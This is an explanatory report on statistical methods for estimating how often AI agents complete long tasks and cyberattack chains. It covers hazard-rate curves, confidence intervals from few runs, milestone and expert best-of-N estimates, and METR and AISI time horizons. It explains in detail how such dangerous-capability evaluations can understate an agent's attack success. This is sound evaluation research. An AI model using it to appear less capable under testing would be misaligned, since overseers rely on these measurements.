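Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, based on METR's results from 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering and related fields. If the hazard rate is constant, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

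If an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about 32% of its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% length of 15 minutes and a half-life of 59 minutes. The ratio is 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

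Humans did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, the rate at 12 hours would be only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles instead of squaring it.)

### Evidence for a falling hazard

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. He had seen a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the curve gives this success rate for a task of length t:

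0.5^((t/h)^k)

The shape parameter, k, describes how the hazard changes with length. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model. Ord describes them as clustering around 0.6 and puts humans at about 0.37.

The table compares agents that all succeed half the time at the same length. The row for a rising hazard is only an illustration.

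| Hazard | k | One-tenth of that length | Twice that length | Ten times that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, human estimate | 0.37 | 74% | 41% | 20% |
| Falling, typical AI estimate | 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| Constant | 1 | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Rising | 1.5 | 98% | 14% | Practically zero |

At ten times the length, an agent with a k of 0.6 succeeds about 65 times as often as one with a constant hazard. Someone who assumed a constant hazard would therefore greatly underestimate the risk from very long attacks. They would also overestimate the agent's reliability on short tasks, where it fails 16% of the time instead of the 7% they would predict.

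These predictions are sensitive to the value of k. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range of k for the most advanced models as 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, the success rate on the longest tasks in the table would be only 0.4%. The predictions also depend on the choice of curve, since METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

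### Evidence for a rising hazard

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Mittal tested nine older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping track of account balances or following a hidden chain of links. A curve of the p^n form fitted best in 28 of the 36 pairings of model and task. In long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard.

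That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average appears to include steps taken after the first mistake. Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so late steps would have low accuracy even if the risk of a first mistake never changed. For example, if an agent had a constant 5% risk of a first mistake at each step and got every step after it wrong, its accuracy in a 32-step chain would fall from 74% over the first 11 steps to 25% over the last 11.

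The task with the hidden chain of links offers better evidence, because it came in several lengths. Under a constant hazard, going from 8 steps to 16 should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps, so its rate at 16 should have been about 75%, but it was only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, instead of the expected 45%. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain why success on this task fell so much faster than a constant hazard would predict.

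### How a mix of tasks can look like a falling hazard

Hamilton and Mittal measured different things. Hamilton's curve describes how success varies with length across the many different tasks in METR's data, not how an agent progresses through a single task. Mittal looked at what happened inside runs and at longer versions of the same kind of task.

The difference matters because a mix of easy and hard tasks can appear to have a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It will succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks, 29% of eight-hour tasks and 27% of nine-hour tasks. It loses 28% of its successes over the first hour of task length, but only 7% of those that remain over the ninth. The loss shrinks because almost all of its successes at eight hours are on the easier kind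 of task, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. In Zhao's simulated data, where every task had a constant hazard but tasks differed in difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord took as typical of AI agents. Zhao also proves that, if tasks vary in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within individual tasks, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

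Mittal's study appears to contain another example. The average success rate per step was 0.61, which would give a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but Mittal projects 42% at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. These are probably averages over separate projections for each pair of model and task. Some pairs almost never fail and keep the average high long after the others have dropped to zero.

METR's tasks seem to vary a lot in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined sets of runs in which the same AI model attempted the same task several times. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of these sets should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so many tasks are much easier or harder for a given model than you would expect from their length. They also found that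 tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run at a similar two-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls, that chance should match the success rate on tasks longer than two hours, and if it rises, on shorter ones.

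When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models when Zhao compared runs from different batches, and in the newer data they did so for three out of five. But when Zhao used only the newer tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The case for a falling hazard is therefore much weaker than it seemed in February, but METR's data do not establish a rising one either.

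### The same steps in a longer task

Even the repeated-run test assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next step. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each in a 24-step version, and eight times each in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48.

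Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of about 32 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Both models became less reliable on steps that they could usually do in a shorter task.

The experiment also measured the hazard directly, by recording the first mistake in each run. If the hazard had been constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have equalled the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, the actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower than that. For gpt-oss-20b, the gap was 13 points at a length of 96. A mix of easy and hard chains can't explain these results, because it would have made the chance of completing the whole chain higher than the square. Both models are small, however, and neither used tools or worked on a network.

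When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, the model's failure rate returned to about the level of a short task. Cyber evaluators who test milestones separately or start an agent partway along the attack path may similarly remove some of the difficulty of a long run. Multiplying those success rates would then overstate the agent's chance of completing the attack from the beginning.

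## Estimating rare full successes from milestones and few runs

The simplest way to estimate how often an agent can complete an attack is to run the attack many times and count the successes. AISI usually makes only ten runs per model, so even if all ten fail, the true success rate could be as high as 31%. Researchers have tried to get more precise estimates by testing milestones separately, but their methods depend on assumptions that can make a capable agent look harmless.

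### What ten runs can show

An agent with success rate p fails ten independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 31%. Ten failures are therefore good evidence against rates above 31% but not against lower ones. Similar reasoning gives an exact 95% interval for any other score. The interval excludes rates so low that a score at least as high as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that a score at least as low would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

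| Finished runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% | Claude Opus 4.5, The Last Ones |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | Kimi K3, The Last Ones |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, first report |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, newer checkpoint |
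| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy |

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two such scores. It gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both models had the same success rate. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant when that probability is below 5%.

| Models compared on The Last Ones | Finished runs | Probability of such a gap by luck |
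|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview (April) | 0 and 3 of 10 | 21% |
| Mythos Preview (April) and its newer checkpoint | 3 and 6 of 10 | 37% |
| Kimi K3 and the newer Mythos Preview | 1 and 6 of 10 | 6% |
| Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview | 0 and 6 of 10 | 1% |

Only the last gap is significant. A single finished run proves that a model can complete the attack, so the April result was a real first for Mythos Preview. But the finished runs alone don't show that it would succeed more often than Opus 4.6.

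A small gap in scores also doesn't show that two models are equally good. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* compares scores of 2 and 3 out of 10. Those scores would be unsurprising if both models finished 25% of runs on average, but also if one finished 10% and the other 50%.

A few runs are enough to distinguish two models when their results differ greatly. On Zero Energy, AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, a split this clean would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. These results don't distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, which also succeeded in every completed run.

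An evaluator would need more than 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At $85 per run, AISI's approximate price for Opus 4.6, 42 runs would cost about $3,600. Ruling out a success rate above 1% would take 368 runs, costing about $31,000, and all of them would have to fail.

The intervals also cover only random variation between runs on one range under fixed conditions. They do not show how the model would do on another network. The shaded bands in AISI's charts of The Last Ones span the worst run to the best at each token budget. Extra runs can therefore only widen these bands, whereas they tend to narrow a confidence interval.

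### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker may be able to try again after a failure. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 30% success rate per run, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 83%. But a score of 3 out of 10 is compatible with success rates from 7% to 65%, so that chance could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Even an agent that failed all ten test runs could have a success rate of 31%, and so an 84% chance of at least one success in the next five.

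Some users need every run to work. A security firm that uses an agent for routine tests of its clients' networks would care about the chance that all k runs succeed, which *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives as p^k, where p is the success rate per run. If p is 30%, the chance of five successes in a row is only 0.2%. An agent can therefore be too unreliable for the firm and still be dangerous when used by someone who can keep trying.

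The 83% figure assumes that the five attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that an agent always succeeds on 30% of company networks and never on the others. Five attempts on one randomly chosen network would then give it a 30% chance of success, the same as a single attempt. Trying five unrelated networks would give it an 83% chance of breaking into at least one. So the formula can greatly overstate the danger to a particular company, while being about right for a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into.

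### The milestone method

If an agent succeeds only once in a thousand runs, ten runs will almost certainly show nothing. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate such low success rates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their milestone method divides a task into ordered milestones and starts the agent at each one, from a prepared state in which someone has already done the earlier work. The evaluator measures how often the agent passes each milestone and multiplies the results:

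P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone after passing the first. The method measures each milestone separately, so it doesn't assume, as the p^n formula does, that all milestones are equally hard.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing each of four milestones, and one failure ends the run. It will finish one run in 625 on average. In 160 full runs, it would make about 200 milestone attempts, 160 of them at the first milestone, and there is a 77% chance that no run would finish. If the evaluator instead split 200 attempts equally among the milestones, the agent would succeed about ten times at each. That is enough to estimate the overall rate roughly, with a typical error of a little over half the true rate.

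*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with as many samples per milestone as full runs, the milestone estimate varies no more between experiments than the count of finished runs does. This does not guarantee that the milestone estimate is accurate.

### Success by another route

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a set of problems for general-purpose AI assistants. The agent worked in a terminal, ran Python code and solved logic and math questions. Each part of a task depended on the one before. The agent used GPT-4o for most tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo for some easier ones. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone.

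They then compared the milestone estimates with two counts of successful full runs. The strict count included only runs in which the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the planned order. By that count, the method worked well, and the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one task. The other count included every run with a correct final answer. The estimates were consistently too low for this count, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

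This happens because the milestones cover only one route to the answer. If an agent completes 20% of its runs by the planned route and another 15% by other routes, its true success rate is 35%, but the estimate from milestones will be about 20%. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks for their natural order, so they expect a larger error on complex tasks, such as fixing a large program, where an agent can often choose which fault to deal with first.

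The final result is usually what matters for a dangerous capability, so this error makes the agent look safer than it is. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the error comes from the method and would affect newer models too. It may be larger for them, since a more capable agent is more likely to find a route the evaluator overlooked. The method suits The Last Ones better than Zero Energy because only The Last Ones has a designed attack path.

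The good result under the strict count is also limited to the method Højmark and colleagues used, which started the agent from states it had reached in its own successful runs. Phuong and colleagues used solutions written by people. A human solution could raise the estimate if it is tidier than anything the agent would have produced, or lower it if it confuses an agent that didn't do the earlier work.

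### Expert best-of-N

When an agent can't pass a milestone even from a prepared state, Phuong and colleagues proposed using expert best-of-N, in which a human expert steers the agent. At each step, the model produces N possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert goes down the list and chooses the first action that seems likely to make progress.

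The method then applies a penalty for the help. If the expert chooses the action in position i, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by:

1 / (i(i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the top action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Phuong and colleagues expressed the penalty for choosing the action in position i as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, a measure of information, because an expert who has to look further down the list gives the agent more information. If an agent needs five actions and the expert chooses positions 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, the help comes to about 9.2 bits and the estimated chance of success is one in 576.

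The formula's weakness is that even the top action halves the estimate. Suppose a task has ten easy steps, and almost anything the model proposes would work. The agent would nearly always succeed by itself, but expert best-of-N would estimate its chance of success as at most one in 1,024. Adding trivial steps to a task therefore lowers the estimate, however reliably the agent performs them.

Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method with importance sampling, which studies a rare event by making it happen more often and then correcting for that change. The proper correction would compare how likely the unaided model is to take an action with how likely the model and expert together are to take it, which the expert's position on the list does not measure. On an easy step the two probabilities are almost equal, so the correction should be close to 1.

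On the same ten tasks, the expert estimates were all too low and had little connection with the true success rates, so they should not be treated as probabilities. The procedure may still be useful for testing whether an agent can do a task at all with a little guidance, and it needs no predefined milestones. But it is slow and expensive because an expert has to read several proposals at every step.

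### Copying the most promising runs

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better methods from research on rare events. Reliability engineers, for instance, estimate very small failure probabilities by breaking a rare failure into a series of more likely events. One family of techniques, multilevel splitting, starts many runs, keeps those that have made the most progress and copies them to replace the others. The copies continue separately, and the process repeats. Multiplying together the fraction of runs kept in each round gives an estimate of the rare event's probability.

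*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a version of splitting to rare behaviors of language models, using the models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. Compared with the alternatives, the method less often estimated a probability of zero for behavior that does occur, and it often estimated small probabilities more accurately. The paper also proposes a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which makes sense when the behavior is dangerous.

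To use splitting on a cyber range, the evaluator would have to copy the whole simulated network mid-run, along with the agent's record of its work. The advantage is that the agent would start each stage from a state it had reached itself. The evaluator would still need a measure of progress, and with a poor one could discard runs that were about to succeed by an unusual route.

### Ten failures at every milestone

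Even a good estimate for one run isn't enough to predict what would happen over many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study this problem when the test record is a clean sheet, meaning the agent failed every attempt at every milestone. They show that the risk over repeated attempts depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

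Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take their main example from "Implement paper", a task with four milestones in Phuong and colleagues' study. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of a complete run succeeding below one in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead asked how many attempts an agent with this record could make before the risk of it completing the task might exceed 1%.

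An "attempt" here is one try at one milestone. A run that passes two milestones and fails the third therefore uses three attempts.

The first step is to calculate how high the agent's success rate could be despite its failures. If it had the same chance p of passing each milestone, it would fail 40 attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^40. This probability falls to 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, so 40 straight failures are compatible with success rates up to roughly that level.

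Now suppose that every failure sends the agent back to the start. To complete the task, it must pass four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088^4, or about 0.006%. In a series of B attempts, such a streak can end in B − 3 places, so the total risk is at most:

(B − 3) × p^4

By the formula, the risk stays within 1% for up to 169 attempts. The formula slightly overstates the risk, because a new streak can't begin in the middle of an old one. A computer-assisted proof that divided the possible success rates into more than a million small regions and checked each one raised the limit to 185.

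If the agent keeps all its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. The limit then drops to ten attempts. The table shows the risk for an agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone.

| Attempts | Risk if every failure erases all progress | Risk if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 50 | At most 0.3% | 65% |
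| 169 | At most 1% | More than 99.9% |

The same 40 failures are therefore consistent with either a very small risk over 169 attempts or near-certain success, depending on the consequences of each failure.

More testing helps much less when the agent keeps its progress. The next table shows how many attempts the agent can make with the risk staying within the limit, at 97.5% confidence. The figures for full reset come from the simple formula, so the first limit is 169 rather than 185.

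| Milestones | Failures at each | Risk limit | Attempts with full reset | Attempts with progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |
| 4 | 10 | 10% | 1,663 | 20 |

Increasing the number of failures at each milestone from 10 to 40 multiplies the limit by more than 200 with full reset, but by less than four if the agent keeps its progress. Testing may become impractical for very large numbers of attempts. To show that the risk over a million attempts is at most 0.01%, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures with full reset and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

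Many real attacks fall between full reset and keeping all progress. A stolen password may still work after the agent loses control of a machine, but a defender who notices the attack may lock the agent out completely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model this with checkpoints that save progress partway through the chain. If a four-milestone task has one checkpoint in the middle, the testing needed for a very low risk grows with roughly the square root of the number of attempts. It grows with the fourth root under full reset and in direct proportion when all progress is kept.

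AISI's ranges combine two of these cases. Each new run is a full reset to the starting state, but within a run, a failed command usually leaves the agent's passwords and access intact, so the agent can try again from the same place. An evaluator who treated every failed command as a full reset would greatly underestimate the risk.

### What a clean sheet assumes

These limits hold only if the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal another way. This assumption failed in Højmark and colleagues' tests, and when it fails, the true risk can be higher than the calculated risk.

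The agent's chance of passing a milestone must also never rise above the rate that applied during testing, whatever has happened earlier in the series. An agent that learns from its failures could break this condition, and so could a hidden cause that affects all attempts together. Suppose an agent always succeeds on networks with a certain misconfiguration, which 10% of networks have, and always fails on the rest. In tests on randomly chosen networks, it would pass each of two milestones 10% of the time, and multiplying these rates would give a 1% chance of passing both. The true chance is 10%, because the agent will pass both milestones on any network with the misconfiguration.

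The most important assumption is that the prepared states resemble the ones the agent would reach by itself, or at least are no harder to continue from. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, a fresh start halfway through a long chain made the remaining steps easier. If prepared states on a cyber range have the same effect, failures from those states are stronger evidence of safety than the calculation assumes. But a prepared state might lack something the agent would have picked up on the way, such as a network map or a tool it had built. The agent could then fail the test and still succeed in a real attack.

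Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do not test this assumption, and an evaluator cannot test it directly if the agent has failed every attempt at the first milestone. Such an agent has never reached a later milestone by itself, so the evaluator has no states that the agent produced to compare with the prepared ones.

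## Converting results into human working time

A milestone count applies only to the range it comes from. To compare models across many tests, evaluators estimate a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Horizons are fairly good for tracking the pace of progress but much worse for predicting whether a model will complete a particular long attack. For the best models, the estimates no longer have a meaningful upper limit.

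### How evaluators fit a horizon

METR introduced the measure in 2025 for software tasks, and AISI uses a version of it for cyber tasks. The evaluator first finds out how long each task takes a skilled human, either by timing people or by asking an expert for an estimate. The model then attempts every task several times. Finally, the evaluator fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. METR's curve gives this chance of success on a task of length t:

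1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls with length. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The horizon for any other success rate p is then:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent makes 20 runs at each of four task lengths.

| Human time | Successful runs |
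|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 of 20 |
| 1 hour | 16 of 20 |
| 4 hours | 10 of 20 |
| 16 hours | 4 of 20 |

The best fit has an h of about four hours and a β of about 1, which gives success rates of 94%, 80%, 50% and 20%. The 50% horizon is therefore four hours and the 80% horizon is one hour. With the same h and a β of 0.5, the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes, so two models with equal 50% horizons can differ greatly in reliability.

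A horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent spends on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

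### How long the tasks take humans

To time its tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. AISI has timed people on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relies on expert estimates for the others. It has only a few timings for the six tasks of eight hours or more.

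These times are rough. In an analysis from March, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take two. The longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and found that correcting for this noise might lower it by 25% to 40%, though it considered the correction very uncertain. The noise also tends to make 80% horizons too short.

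The listed times are also longer than the same tasks would take in an ordinary job, because the people METR timed lacked context. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone already familiar with the project. This matters less for a cyberattack, because an intruder usually doesn't know the network either.

Other errors make horizons too short. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so its estimate can be too low for a task that several people failed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47%.

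### Doubling times

Evaluators measure the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of leading models, plotted by release date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. This revision raised the estimated yearly growth in the 80% horizon from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold.

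The trend was based on only a few models, so any one of them might have distorted it. AISI checked by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell in May whether their results were the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

METR's results for software are similar. AISI calculated from them that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's software horizons grew more slowly from 2019 through 2025, doubling a little less than twice a year. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the estimated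 50% horizon had risen from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. If every listed human time were twice the true value, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects only long tasks would still distort the trend. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

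Equal proportional gains in the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. METR's two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian therefore conclude that raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though a chart of horizons would show both as tenfold gains.

### When models solve the longest tasks

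To estimate a model's horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. These results set a lower limit on the horizon, because a model with a short horizon would have failed some of those tasks. They don't set an upper limit, because a longer horizon always brings the predicted success rates closer to 100%, so a perfect score fits a horizon of a thousand hours even better than one of a hundred.

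A few failures are not enough to estimate a model's horizon reliably. If a model succeeds 95% of the time on 12-hour tasks, and nobody knows how steeply its success rate falls on longer ones, then its horizon on METR's curve depends almost entirely on β, which sets the curve's steepness.

| β | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 161 hours | 1,624 hours |
| 1 | 57 hours | 228 hours |
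| 2 | 26 hours | 52 hours |

AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens partly because, without the limit, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the resulting horizons understate what they can do with more tokens.

METR (2026) ran into the same ceiling, acknowledging in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In February it gave Opus 4.6's time horizon a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

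Because so few long tasks constrain the curve, results on short tasks can move the horizon in unexpected ways. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record, because the curve no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks and could drop more steeply. The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks, and was 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR used only tasks it had never published. Opus 4.6 had done especially well on a handful of public tasks, apparently without having trained on them.

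METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 came closer than models from a year earlier.

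### Horizons outside the test suite

METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and it warns that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the difference is enormous. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

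Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap, because Naam's METR figures were converted into hours from an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than taken from horizons METR had measured for these models. Critics have also suggested that some of the companies' internal tasks were impossible. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite, so there is a gap, though its size is uncertain.

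A horizon therefore overstates what a model can do in ordinary work. The overstatement may be smaller for hacking, where an attacker either gets the data or doesn't, and an agent can often see immediately whether an exploit worked.

### Eight-hour tasks and a 20-hour chain

GPT-5.5 solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks, though one only without the token limit. But it finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour range, in only 3 of 10 runs.

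The extra length alone doesn't explain the drop if success falls as gradually as it does in METR's data. METR's horizons imply a β of about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6 for Opus 4.6. If GPT-5.5 succeeds on 83% of ten-hour tasks, roughly its score under the token limit, then with a β in that range it should succeed on 71% to 77% of 20-hour tasks. Even at 71%, the chance of finishing three or fewer of ten runs is less than 1%.

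But the range is also a chain of 32 milestones that take an expert an average of 37.5 minutes each. The same curve gives the chance of passing one 37.5-minute task, and then of passing 32 in a row.

| β | Chance of passing one 20-hour task | Chance of passing 32 tasks of 37.5 minutes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 77% | 30% |
| 1 | 71% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 98% |

With a β of 0.6, treating the range as a chain predicts the 30% that AISI observed, while treating it as a single task predicts 77%. The exact match is a coincidence, since the starting figures are rough and the milestones are not equally hard. But the table shows that predictions for the same 20 hours of work can differ widely depending on how the work is divided, and that a chain is not always harder than a single task. The two calculations would always agree only if the hazard were constant.

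The chain calculation also depends on the part of the curve where success is nearly certain, which evaluators know least about. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A model could therefore have a very long 50% horizon and still fail small steps often enough to ruin most of its runs.

METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that is hard to split up. A thousand separate one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. The Last Ones partly fits this definition. Its milestones can't be done in parallel, but many may need little from the earlier work beyond a password or a foothold. By contrast, someone debugging a complex program has to remember what each failed attempt revealed.

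Small samples could also explain the difference between the two results. A model able to solve only 54% of such tasks would still solve all six about 2.5% of the time, and three finished runs out of ten are compatible with a success rate as high as 65%, so the results might not conflict. The figure of 20 hours is an estimate, and if it is as uncertain as METR's estimates, the true time could be 80 hours. The single-task calculation with a β of 1 would then predict a 38% success rate. The range may also require skills that the narrow tasks don't test.

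Predicting GPT-5.5's score on the range from its results on long narrow tasks would have overstated the risk. The opposite inference is also unsafe, because a model that stalls in a long chain might still solve a single hard problem of the same length, such as finding a serious flaw in widely used software. AISI left its ranges out when fitting horizons because it had only two at the time. To separate the effects of length and chaining, it would need timed tasks of equal length, some chained and some single problems.

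## How the compute budget changes the result

A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use before the evaluator stops it. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, its estimate of the best models' 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. A small budget can therefore understate what a capable agent can do, though few users would pay for some of the abilities that a very large budget can reveal.

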